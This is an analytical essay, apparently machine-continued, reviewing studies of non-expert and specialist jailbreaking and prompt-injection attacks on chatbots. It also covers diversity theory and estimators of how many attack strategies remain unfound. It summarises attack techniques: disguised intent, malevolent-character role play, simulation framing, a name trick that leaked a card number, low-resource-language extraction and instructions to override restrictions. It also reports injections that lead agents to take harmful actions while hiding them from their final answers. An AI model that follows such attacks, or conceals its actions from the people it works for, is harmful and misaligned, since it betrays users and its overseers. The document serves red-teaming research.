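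This fits chunking theory well. Someone who has seen many kinds of flaw can recognize more of them, even if she examines a program in the same order as everyone else. It also counts against the idea that a beginner's ignorance is an advantage in itself. Votipka concludes that people need an in-depth understanding of possible vulnerabilities, and he turned next to work on education.

Luchins gave people five water jar problems in a row with the same solution, whereas these experts had learned from many different problems. Repeating one method may build a habit, and varied practice gives people alternatives. Comparing experts with non-experts cannot prove this, because experience was not randomly assigned, and more curious or talented people may have sought out more variety.

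### When to expect outsiders to do well

Outsiders are most useful when each attempt takes little time and carries little risk. Any one outsider will probably fail, but an organization that can try many needs only one success, and small independent chances add up across people as they do across one attacker's attempts. Ten specialists who rely on the same mistaken assumption will all fail for the same reason. Recruiting many outsiders works badly if each attempt takes a month in a laboratory or puts a patient at risk, because the organization has to bear the consequences of every failure.

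Clear feedback also helps outsiders, because it replaces some of the judgment they lack. Anyone can see whether a clock keeps time, but a beginner at chess can't tell whether her attack is sound. When results are slow or ambiguous, an expert has to sort the good ideas from the bad, and fifty outsiders may only give her more ideas to review. Experts benefit from feedback too, as the players who avoided the blunder did, so clear feedback narrows their advantage over outsiders but doesn't necessarily reverse it.

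Even when attempts take little effort and feedback is clear, outsiders have an advantage only if the solution lies outside the field's habits. Otherwise, specialists will find it sooner. Nobody can be sure in advance which is the case, but repeated failure by good specialists is a reasonable sign that the solution lies outside those habits, and specialists had already failed this way on most of InnoCentive's problems before outsiders saw them. Attempts on a chatbot take little effort and its refusals are usually obvious, but it is much less clear whether the specialists who attack chatbots share a habit that outsiders could avoid.

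## Do non-experts beat specialists at attacking AI systems?

One experiment has compared novices and experts directly by asking them to attack the same chatbot. The experts did better on average, but the researchers thought the novices' ideas were more varied. Newer studies support the first finding better than the second.

### Ninety-two people and one request

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth. All had used ChatGPT before, and nearly two-thirds were between 18 and 25. Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers classed the 46 who chose 5 or lower as novices and the 46 who chose 6 or higher as experts. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, and the other half had to work without any language model.

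Participants all had to get GPT-3.5 to answer the same request for a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. Yu and colleagues explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples, because they might have influenced what people tried. Participants worked alone and made as many attempts as they liked.

The researchers sorted the replies into four levels, from a refusal (0) to a detailed answer (3). They scored each participant on their best reply and on the total of all their replies. The experts reached the top two levels more often and generally had higher totals, while some novices got only refusals.

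Yu and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, and persistence could explain part of it. Someone who makes thirty attempts can collect more points than someone who makes five, and has more chances to get one very good reply. The participants failed at least 766 times in total, or about eight times each, but the results do not show whether experts made more attempts.

The researchers tested whether ChatGPT's help made a difference and found no significant effect (*p* = 0.12). This is weak evidence that the help was useless, because their test statistic implies a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between people with and without help, and an experiment of this size would miss a real effect that small more often than it would find it. Nine of the 46 people who had help also used it badly, asking ChatGPT to write the jailbreak for them, which it refused to do.

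### How the novices and experts worked

Of the 46 novices, 39 sent the bare request, usually at the start, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. The bare request never worked. Nearly half of the novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and these failed too.

Most experts imitated jailbreaks they already knew, often reusing the same excuses and the same names for imaginary AI models. Yu and colleagues report that 41 experts, or 95.3 percent, did this, but 41 out of 46 is 89 percent. The reported percentage would be correct for a group of 43.

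Yu and colleagues judged the novices' prompts to be "even more diverse". This may be because novices had fewer examples in mind, which would fit the experiments on mental set, in which a familiar method keeps people from seeing another. But the researchers did not measure diversity. They could have counted the strategies each person tried and compared people who made the same number of attempts.

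Their main example is a group of prompts in which novices claimed to need the fake story to protect somebody from harm. Everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer, although the researchers don't report how many people tried it. They classify it as a new pattern within disguised intent, a category they had already identified in a collection of 448 jailbreaks from the internet. In Boden's terms, these novices were exploring a familiar space rather than transforming it.

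After the experiment, participants suggested two strategies that nobody had tried. The researchers tested both, and neither worked well.

The novices had habits too, and 39 of them sent the same hopeless message. This did them little harm here because they had unlimited attempts. On a service that suspends users after a few suspicious requests, it might get a novice suspended before she tried her more original ideas.

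The largest problem with the experiment is its definition of an expert. A person who rates herself 6 out of 10 may be confident rather than skilled, and few participants rated themselves 8 or higher. The experiment therefore compares people who say they know something about jailbreaking with people who say they know less, and can't show how someone with years of practice would have done. It also used one task and a model that is now several generations old.

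### A practised red-teamer against random choice

The research organisation FAR.AI tested a specialist. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak components, such as false claims of authority and ways of encoding text, mostly from public sources. One experienced red-teamer combined them by hand into 500 attacks, and software combined them at random into 1,000.

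The researchers tried these attacks on leading models in the summer of 2026, using requests in five dangerous areas, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one area.

| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among the red-teamer's 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
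| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The red-teamer's attacks were universal about 12 times as often as the random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. They were also more likely to work in several areas at once. The red-teamer's advantage came from knowing to leave out components that contributed nothing or made an attack worse, many of which appeared in the random attacks.

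However, the red-teamer's attacks and the random ones tended to succeed on the same combinations of model and subject area. Across ten such combinations, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expert guidance makes attacks on known weak points more effective but does not uncover different weak points.

That conclusion partly follows from the design. The red-teamer had to use the same 67 components as the software, spread the attacks evenly over 23 basic strategies and write them without adapting to the models' replies. Nobody could have invented a new strategy under those rules. The correlation also shows only the subjects on which each model is poorly protected, and two very different attacks could succeed on the same subject.

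Software that chooses at random is also a poor substitute for a beginner. It started with components that experienced people had collected and adapted, whereas most of Yu's novices started by typing the forbidden request. A beginner might do worse than the software, or might think of something that was not among the 67 components. The study shows that a specialist can use existing ideas much better than random choice does, at least on models with weaker defences.

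### Different kinds of expertise

An attacker may know a lot about AI models and nothing about computer security, or the reverse. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) asked 41 participants in a 24-hour university competition about both kinds of knowledge. The participants looked for hidden text by cracking codes, taking programs apart and breaking into websites. They used AI as an assistant and did not attack it, so the results apply to attacks on AI only by analogy.

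People who knew a lot about both AI and security generally scored highest. Among those with little security knowledge but plenty of AI experience, 64 percent earned intermediate or high scores, while 85 percent of those with little of either solved one challenge or none. Tang and colleagues infer that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge.

This inference has two problems. The researchers measured AI expertise by the number of security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so anyone who scored high had also practised security. The group sizes also look wrong. A result of 64 percent requires a group of at least 11 people, but the study's breakdown of participants seems to leave only three with high AI expertise and low security expertise.

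The chat logs are more informative about attacks. People with little AI experience were just over half of the players but had 91 percent of the cases in which the assistant's safety rules got in the way. One player asked it outright for a target's social security number, the same mistake as sending GPT-3.5 the bare request for fake news. People who use AI a lot probably learn which wording triggers a refusal, and can do so during ordinary work.

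Knowledge of the subject matters too, especially for telling whether an attack has worked. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment at Anthropic in which 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on the company's models. Some attacks asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, but the researchers could not be sure that the crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to judge the answers. None asked for harmful code, although the models had been trained on some code. The researchers thought that domain experts might have tried this.

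A domain expert may also notice a failure that other people would miss. At Penn State in 2023, 52 students and staff submitted 75 prompts to a contest for getting biased answers from AI tools. Guo, Venkit and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine of them for *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*. One, who had a master's degree in religious studies but would count as a non-expert in AI, recommended asking about a subject you know well, because you can then tell when the answer leaves out one side of the story.

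Guo and colleagues compared the contestants' strategies with those in published research by experts. Both groups used role play and pretended to be doing research. Only the experts manipulated the small units of text that a model processes, and only the contestants drew on what they knew about history, politics or neglected groups. Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*, a press release about the study, calls the contestants' strategies "just as effective" as the experts' technical ones. The study does not support this, because no experts took part and the researchers compared types of strategy instead of success rates. The contestants weren't all amateurs either, since the nine interviewees included a cybersecurity student and a computer science student.

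Skill with words is harder to classify, because nobody needs a qualification in it. ZME Science's *We can still easily get AI to say all sorts of dangerous things* describes a study in which researchers got past a model's safeguards with ordinary persuasive language and no technical tricks. Such an attack may still require skill, like that of a negotiator or con artist.

Persuasion seems less useful when nobody is having a conversation with the model. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public contest, people planted prompt injections in emails, files and web pages. To succeed, an injection had to make the AI agent that read it carry out a harmful action, usually without revealing this in its final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorted the attacks into 27 strategies. Imitating the model's own reasoning,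 which takes some knowledge of how models work, succeeded 4.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.9 percent for switching languages and 1.6 percent for emotional manipulation.

Promising rewards or threatening punishment, which requires no technical knowledge, did nearly as well as fake reasoning, at 4.0 percent. These differences are also uncertain, because the average attempt used four strategies at once and a few very active people could skew the figures for any one strategy.

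### A few people make most of the attacks

The Arena's 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer ones have since replaced. The 50 most active people, about one in nine, made roughly 88 percent of the attempts and had a similar share of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

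The figures suggest another explanation if we assume that the same 50 people led in both attempts and successes:

| | Top 50 people | Other 414 people |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per person | about 4,800 | about 80 |
| Successes per person | about 150 | 2 or 3 |
| Attack success rate | 3.2% | 3.2% |

On this assumption, the leaders' success rate per attempt was no higher than everyone else's, and they had more successes because they made far more attempts. They may still have been more skilled, since they could have spent more of their time on the strongest models. Early success may also have encouraged them to continue. But a ranking by total successes can't separate skill from persistence, so a company that hired the top 50 might mainly be hiring people who had more time to make attempts.

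Some individuals did find unusually useful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues searched for attack texts that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes, and found five groups. The largest group, in which the attacker tells the agent that it is inside a simulation, worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and on nine models. One person wrote all 63 attacks in that group. Three other people each wrote one of the next three groups in full, and nine people contributed to the fifth.

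The search method was likely to find groups of attacks with a single author, because the software grouped attacks that were close in meaning and people have good reason to reuse a template that works. More than four people in the contest may therefore have been able to devise such a template. Those 63 successes were essentially one idea, so a count of successes is a poor measure of the number of ideas.

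Anthropic's crowdworkers were almost as unequal as the Arena's competitors. About 50 of them made about 80 percent of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues also estimated each worker's effectiveness separately from their output, and found that some were much better than others. These estimates are better evidence of differences in skill than the number of attacks each worker made, which partly reflects how they were paid. Anthropic paid most workers a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some workers used a template that asked for an insulting word for one group after another.

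A contest in September 2025 appears to show the opposite pattern. HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes, and Hack The Box, a training site for hackers, set 11 challenges over ten days. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 217 of the 504 people who registered solved at least one challenge. Among those 217, the median number solved was 10, and 72 people solved all 11.

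The researchers describe a sharp division between an elite and a long tail of less experienced players. But the median was 10 out of 11, so it would be at least as accurate to say that most active players did very well and that the challenges were too easy to separate them. Players could solve each challenge only once, which meant nobody could repeat a success to build a lead like those in the Arena. How unequal attackers seem therefore depends a good deal on what the organizers count.

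The last challenge, which required several steps, did separate stronger players from weaker ones. Only 74 players solved it, and 73 of them had solved at least 10 challenges. Among the 93 players who had solved fewer than 10, 46 tried the last challenge and one succeeded. If hard attacks were mostly a matter of luck, more of the weaker players should have solved it.

### Who were the top finders?

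None of these studies shows whether the best attackers were specialists. Dziemian and colleagues note that people in the Arena had different levels of red-teaming experience, but they analyse the results by model, scenario and strategy, not by participant. Bozdemir and colleagues worked with anonymised records. In Anthropic's experiment, 115 of the 324 crowdworkers answered a survey about themselves anonymously, so the researchers couldn't link the answers to anyone's results.

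The study of the university security competition does report competitors' backgrounds, which show how easily a knowledgeable winner could be mistaken for an amateur. Eight of the ten highest scorers had attended no more than two earlier competitions, and four of them had attended none. Yet seven of the eight reported at least an intermediate knowledge of the subjects. One of them, who had attended a single earlier competition, reported more knowledge than either teammate and earned 60 percent of the team's points.

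A simple attack can also come from a trained person. In 2023, more than 2,000 people attacked eight chatbots at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Michigan Public (2023) reported that one of them, a cybersecurity student, told a chatbot that his name was the credit card number on file and then asked it what his name was. The chatbot gave him the number. His messages contained nothing technical. Someone who sees only the successful prompts, and not who wrote them, may conclude that no expertise was involved.

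A collection of attacks can also overstate how many discoveries come from specialists. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tests 28 jailbreaks, most of which came from experienced red-teamers attacking safeguards in real use. The researchers chose the jailbreaks themselves, partly from bug-bounty submissions and the work of government institutes. A collection from those sources would contain mostly specialists' work, such as the 19 jailbreaks that disguise text with a cipher seem to be, even if other people were finding just as much.

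### Success rates, best results and new strategies

The evidence suggests that people who know more succeed more often on average. Yu's self-rated experts did better than novices, and the red-teamer at FAR.AI did far better than chance. The size of the advantage probably depends on the target. The designers of *Cracking Aegis* wanted players to finish the game, and almost all of them did, so expertise could have helped very little there. At the other extreme, neither the red-teamer's prepared attacks nor the random ones included a universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Specialists should have the greatest advantage on systems between these extremes, where an attack is possible but most attempts fail.

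Several non-experts together may match one specialist's best result, and a company may be able to recruit several for every specialist. Suppose, for illustration, that a specialist has a 40 percent chance of breaking a system in an afternoon and a non-expert has a 10 percent chance. If five non-experts work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. Real beginners are not fully independent, however, because many of them start with the same message. For difficult attacks, a non-expert's chance may also be far below 10 percent. The last challenge in the 2025 contest suggests this, although the weaker players there were not necessarily non-experts.

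The two pieces of evidence on new strategies conflict. Yu and colleagues had the impression that novices tried more varied ideas. But when Anthropic's staff informally attacked the company's models in 2022, a few of them found that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked. Ganguli and colleagues report that this type of attack was missing from their crowdworkers' data, which covered nearly 39,000 attempts by some 300 people. By that winter, the attack was a standard trick among hobbyists.

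Neither case was a fair comparison. The staff knew the models well and could experiment freely, while the crowdworkers earned more by working quickly. Yu's novices had no such pressure, but people had been discussing their model's weaknesses online for months, so the ideas they came up with were often already known. A better comparison would give specialists and non-experts the same pay, the same number of attempts and a newly released model. Judges who did not know who had written each attack would then count the working strategies that the developer had never seen.

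## Does a more diverse red team find more?

If a developer counts only strategies it had never seen, a tester's value depends on what her colleagues find as well as on her own skill. A tester who finds ten strategies adds nothing if her team has already found the same ten.

### Coverage and overlap

Coverage is the share of a system's weaknesses that a team finds. Two testers who each find 10 working strategies find 12 between them if they share 8 (10 + 10 − 8), and 19 if they share only 1. A weaker tester can therefore add more new strategies than a stronger one. In the first case, the second tester adds 2 strategies to the first tester's 10. A weaker tester who finds only 5, of which the first tester already has 1, adds 4.

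A developer can fix every weakness its testers report, so it benefits from each different one. In many other kinds of work, only the best idea counts. For example, a city that asks ten engineers to design a bridge will build only one of the designs.

But a tester whose 20 unusual strategies all fail adds nothing to the list, however different she is from her colleagues. A developer therefore has to decide how much skill to give up for variety, and a well-known theorem seems to offer an answer.

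### The theorem that diversity trumps ability

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagine an organization that has tested 1,000 capable applicants on a hard problem. It could hire the 20 highest scorers or 20 applicants chosen at random. Hong and Page set out conditions under which the random group does better.

In their model, people search a set of possible solutions, each of which has a value. Every solver has a fixed search rule, φ. If she starts at solution *x*, she stops at φ(*x*), which is at least as good as *x*. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

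- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best one, the population includes at least one solver who would not stop there.
- One solver has a better average result than all the others.

A group gets stuck only where every member would get stuck. Under these assumptions, there are (with probability one) numbers *N*₁ and *N*, with *N* larger, such that a group of *N*₁ randomly drawn solvers does better than a group of the *N*₁ best solvers from a random pool of *N*.

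The proof has two steps. First, as the random group grows, it eventually includes, for every solution except the best, somebody who can improve on it, so the group always reaches the best one. Second, as *N* grows, the larger draw includes more copies of the single best solver, until they take all the top *N*₁ places. These copies all get stuck on the same solutions, so together they do no better than she does alone.

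Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which they placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver has three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moves clockwise by one of them whenever that takes it to a higher value. When none of its steps does, the next member of the group takes over from the same point. The group stops when no member can reach a higher value. The table shows average results over 50 runs.

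| Group size | Longest possible step | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random groups did better because the best solvers tended to have similar step lengths. But the solvers differed little in ability. In one typical run, the best solver averaged 87.3 working alone and the worst averaged 84.3. Choosing ten solvers at random instead of the ten best lowered the average individual score by only 1.5 points. Red-teamers can differ much more in ability, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, so choosing them at random could weaken a team much more.

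### Wrong, trivial or neither?

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that Hong and Page's theorem was incorrect as stated and trivial once corrected. The error is a missing assumption that no two solutions are equally good. Without it, solvers can keep moving between equally good solutions without improving.

In a reply printed with The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study*, Page wrote that he and Hong had neglected to include this assumption, and that ties have zero probability when values are random. His answer is fair because adding the assumption repairs the theorem.

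Thompson's charge of triviality is harder to answer. In her example, each face of a die stands for a solver, and number 1 is the best. Fifty rolls pick a random group of 50, which will almost certainly include all six solvers, who together always find the best solution. The best 50 solvers from 10,000 rolls will all be copies of number 1, who sometimes gets stuck. The random group therefore wins, but the theorem has in effect compared all six solvers with one of them.

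No company can hire fifty identical testers, and even two people with the same training don't get stuck in exactly the same places. Hong and Page note that the identical solvers result from their simplified version, and that in a more general version the best solvers are only similar. Even so, the theorem doesn't help a company choose 10 testers from 100 applicants, because it may hold only for far larger numbers of people than are available.

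Page later made a more modest claim. In a 2007 book he had written that the theorem was true "just as 1+1=2 is true", but he titled his reply to the critics "Ability Can Trump Diversity (It also may not)". He wrote that a group's potential depends on both how many tools its members have and how different those tools are.

Thompson also reran the simulation and found that groups with the highest possible diversity, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the random groups succeeded because of randomness, not diversity.

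### When experts win

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) give a better explanation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Hong and Page's measure compares two solvers position by position, so it counts (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although both solvers try the same three step lengths. A group can therefore get the maximum diversity score while trying few distinct step lengths. When Grim and colleagues built groups that covered as many step lengths as possible, those groups clearly beat random ones. The advantage seems to come from coverage, which a red team also needs.

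They confirmed the original result too. With groups of nine, the random solvers beat the best solvers in 97.6 percent of 1,000 runs. But Grim and colleagues object to treating the best solvers in this simulation as experts. Every point has a random value, so there is no particular reason to expect a solver who does well on one circle to do well on another. A real expert can also solve new problems of the same kind.

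To model expertise, Grim and colleagues gave random values to only some of the points and filled in the values between them along straight lines, so that neighbouring points had similar values. On these smoother circles, solvers who did well once tended to do well again. When the randomly set points were more than about four steps apart on average, groups of the best solvers slightly outperformed random groups. With an average gap of six steps, the best solvers scored 0.760 and the random groups 0.756.

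Random groups again outperformed groups of the best solvers when the range of possible steps was larger. With an average gap of eight, for example, they did better once steps could be as long as 24. Making groups larger also gave random solvers an advantage, as did letting everyone search at once instead of taking turns. Groups that mixed the best solvers with random ones often did better than groups of either kind alone.

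It is hard to say which of these cases is most like attacking a chatbot. A slight rewording can turn a refusal into an answer, just as neighbouring points on a circle with random values can have very different values. But experienced attackers do well on more than one model, which they could not do if each model were a new set of random numbers. There are also very many possible strategies, which should favour variety.

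The simulations are too abstract to show whether a more diverse red team finds more. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicates and analyses Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models provide no reliable evidence of when it does. The models also score a group on reaching one good solution, whereas a red team should keep every weakness it finds along the way.

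### Different ways of being different

Hong and Page's result concerns cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions, which they distinguish from differences in identity such as gender, age and ethnicity. People's backgrounds may well shape how they think, but two people of different nationalities who took the same security course may attack a chatbot in much the same way. Hong and Page also warn that demographically diverse groups often have more conflict and less trust, but *Making better decisions in groups* points out that people who are unlike us can make us reconsider our own position.

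Psychologists have found only weak relationships between these differences and the work of real teams. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Ute Hülsheger and colleagues found that innovation at work had a correlation of about 0.16 with differences in job-related attributes such as training and profession, and about −0.13 with differences in attributes such as age, gender and ethnicity. Günter Stahl and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis of 108 studies found that culturally diverse teams were more creative but had more conflict and were less cohesive.

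Lukas Wallrich and colleagues published a much larger meta-analysis in 2024, based on 615 reports. Demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity all correlated positively with team performance, but each correlation was below 0.1. Even at 0.1, only about 53 of every 100 teams in the more diverse half would also be in the better-performing half, compared with 50 if diversity and performance were unrelated. The correlations were more positive when the work was complex or required creativity.

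These studies may underestimate how much diversity could help a red team. Most teams have to agree on a joint product, so misunderstandings and quarrels can cancel the benefit of having more ideas, but red-teamers can work separately and send their findings to somebody who combines them. Also, the studies measured how well teams performed, not how many distinct weaknesses they would find. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent study with red teams.

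Unlike a tester's age or gender, the languages she speaks directly affect which attacks she can try. A Khmer speaker, for example, can attack a model in Khmer. Translation software now lets other people send the same attack, but a native speaker can still better judge whether the reply is harmful or merely clumsy.

### Who took part and what they found

Majumdar and colleagues argue that technical staff are best suited to investigating model vulnerabilities, while policy experts, ethicists and domain specialists can identify other kinds of problem. This is plausible, but they offer no data comparing one kind of team with another.

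In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises. They found that crowdsourced teams typically concentrated on risks where attacks succeeded easily, so harder ones may have gone untested. Subject-matter experts pursued different risks and explored them in more detail. But the crowds had strict time limits and the experts usually had fewer restrictions, so crowds with more time might have looked for different risks.

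In autumn 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited the public to join a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how the nonprofit Humane Intelligence recruited for the red-teaming part. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 people did. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make factual errors and a television guide reveal spoilers. The wider pilot tested seven applications from five organizations (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues).

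Kennedy and colleagues argue for large, diverse and multidisciplinary red teams, but they report no comparison group and do not break down results by type of participant. The published account therefore shows only that open entry changed who took part. Enrolment is also a weak measure of participation, since some people who sign up for an online event never make an attempt.

The organizers then drew a smaller team from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise at CAMLIS 2024, a conference on machine learning and information security. Four organizations submitted AI products for testing. Kennedy and colleagues report that choosing by score still produced a team with a broad range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines. This is weak evidence that the best performers are not all alike, although people with different backgrounds may use the same strategies.

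The organizers of this exercise filled both teams with top scorers, so the exercise cannot show whether a more varied team would have found more. They could have tested Hong and Page's claim directly by filling one team with top scorers and the other with people chosen at random from everyone who had enrolled.

### Nine countries and their stereotypes

Diversity changed what people looked for in a challenge that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organized in late 2024. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* describes workshops in which 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, chose the three kinds of bias that most concerned them in their own country. India's experts included caste, and South Korea's included physical appearance. A team of American engineers might not have listed either.

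The experts then spent half a day testing four models, all now out of date. They wrote as ordinary users rather than attackers, in English and in a regional language, and collected 1,335 biased replies, most of them after a single prompt. The total works out to about 25 per person, although IMDA gives the figure as about 30. Questions that presented a stereotype as a compliment worked particularly well.

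Regional languages accounted for 69.4 percent of these successes. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, though it acknowledges that the participants' language skills influenced the result. The percentage alone can't show that safeguards are weaker, because it is a share of successes rather than a success rate. If participants wrote about 69 percent of their prompts in regional languages, they would have got this result from models that were equally biased in every language. Also, no group from outside the region tried to find the same biases.

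A second challenge, in 2026, tested whether applications would leak protected data. According to IMDA, it involved more than 80 experts from 14 countries, with backgrounds in AI research, cybersecurity, linguistics and sociology. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that extracting the data from one application took more than an hour and 58 techniques in English, but only a single simple question in Khmer.

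This is more direct evidence that speaking another language can help a tester find something, but it is only one striking example. If the tester attacked in English first, she may also have learned from those attempts what to ask for. The organizers could check for this by having one group start in English and another in Khmer.

### Who decides what is harmful?

A diverse group may also disagree about whether a reply is harmful. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in 2024 with a method called STAR. They gave red-teamers detailed instructions about which rule to attack and, sometimes, which demographic group to target. Members of the targeted group and people outside it then judged the replies, and the members were more likely to say that the model had broken a rule.

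The comparison in this project concerned the judges. It shows that the choice of judges can change how many failures a red team reports, even if the attacks are the same. A developer that recruits a more diverse team and lets its members judge their own results could therefore see more reported failures even if no one has found a new strategy.

Some organizations might settle disagreements by a vote. *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) models a vote in which each person has some chance of copying an opinion leader. Here, a group is more diverse when fewer people copy. Suppose the leader is always wrong, and people copy the leader 10 percent of the time and are 40 percentage points more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. Cutting the rate of copying to just under 4 percent would then raise the group's guaranteed minimum chance of being right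 as much as increasing the 40 points to 50.

Asking judges to decide before they talk to one another would be an easy way to reduce copying. But Karge's model assumes exactly one answer is correct. When people disagree about whether a joke insults their religion, a majority vote may hide the minority's objection.

### Why newcomers matter in bug bounties

Thomas Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public bug-bounty programmes on HackerOne and reported in 2017 that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls quickly. They also found that companies can hardly raise rewards fast enough to make up for it. Researchers therefore have good reason to move to a newly launched programme, where the easy flaws haven't been found yet.

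An established programme needs a steady supply of new people, because each person brings a set of methods and has less to contribute once she has tried them. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic, where employees' efforts to test Claudius slowed before the newspaper reporters arrived.

This is evidence for bringing in newcomers, which is not quite the same as evidence for diversity. Newcomers add time and effort even if they think exactly like the people they replace. Extra people also compete for the same rewards, and many may report a flaw that somebody else has already found. To separate the two effects, a company could compare equal numbers of newcomers from the usual background and from other fields. (As on the leaderboards of red-teaming contests, it would have to allow for the few people who do most of the work.)

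### How much is left to find?

A developer that has collected a few hundred successful attacks would like to know how many strategies it has missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they use the animals they have seen to estimate how many species live in a forest. Their methods rely on the rarest sightings, because a survey that is still finding new species has probably missed others.

Good–Turing estimation, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next observation will be something new:

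chance of a new strategy ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Here *n* is the number of successful attacks and *f*₁ is the number of strategies seen exactly once. If 12 of 200 successful attacks use a strategy that appears only once, the chance that the next success uses an unseen strategy is about 12/200, or 6 percent.

Twelve of the 200 attacks used a strategy that none of the other 199 used. Each of those 12 would have counted as new if it had come last, so the next attack should have about a 6% chance of using a new strategy.

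This doesn't tell the developer how many strategies remain, because a 6 percent chance could come from one unseen strategy or from fifty very rare ones. The statistician Anne Chao's estimator, called Chao1, gives a lower bound on the total:

total ≥ *S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

*S* is the number of strategies seen so far, and *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Suppose a different collection of attacks contains 27 strategies, of which 6 appear once and 3 appear twice. The estimated total is 27 + 6²/(2 × 3), or 33, so at least six strategies probably remain undiscovered.

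The estimate is rough because it relies on so few rare strategies. A common correction for small samples gives about 31 instead of 33. The result also depends on what the analyst counts as a separate strategy. If she counts every invented job title as one, many more strategies will appear only once, and the search will look far from finished.

### What copying does to the estimates

Both formulas assume that each observation is an independent draw from the same source. Red-teamers break this assumption whenever they copy one another. Suppose that three of the six strategies seen once appear in a group chat, and one other person successfully tries each of them. Nobody has discovered anything, but the estimate changes a good deal:

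| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies seen | 27 | 27 |
| Seen once | 6 | 3 |
| Seen twice | 3 | 6 |
| Estimated minimum total | 33 | about 28 |

The estimated number of undiscovered strategies falls from six to less than one because copying makes rare strategies look common. A developer who trusted the new estimate might stop testing too early.

A tester who repeats herself causes the same problem. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, counting one competitor's 63 versions of the same attack as independent sightings would make it seem that people kept discovering her idea. A better method is to count how many people found each strategy, then use the number of strategies found by exactly one person and the number found by exactly two. Organizers would still have to exclude anyone who learned the strategy from someone else, most reliably by keeping testers apart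 until they have submitted their results.

Even when testers work independently, the estimates apply only to more testing of the same system by the same kind of people. If ten specialists who took the same course worked alone and kept finding the same 20 strategies, no strategy would have been found only once, so the formulas would suggest that none remain. That would be a reasonable forecast for an eleventh specialist from the course, but a poor guide to what a linguist or a con artist might find.

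The two testers from the beginning illustrate the same difficulty. Ecologists also estimate the size of a population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many they catch both times. To estimate the total number of strategies in the same way, we can multiply the two testers' totals and divide by the number they share. If each finds 10 and they share 8, the estimate is 100/8, or about 12, so together they would have found nearly all of them. If they share only 1, the estimate is 100, but an estimate based on a single match is very uncertain.

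But two testers may have 8 strategies in common because few others exist or because they think alike, and a developer can't tell which from their results alone. To find out, the developer can bring in a third tester with different training and not tell her what the first two found. If she is skilled and mostly finds the same strategies, the list is probably close to complete for attacks of that difficulty. If she finds six new ones, the first two testers overlapped because of their shared habits.

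## How do human attackers compare with automated ones?

A developer that wants to find attacks its staff might not think of could also use software. Automated tools can send thousands of messages, and some now generate their own attacks. Researchers have mostly measured how often these tools succeed, and have paid less attention to whether they find the same attacks as people.

### Scripts against typing

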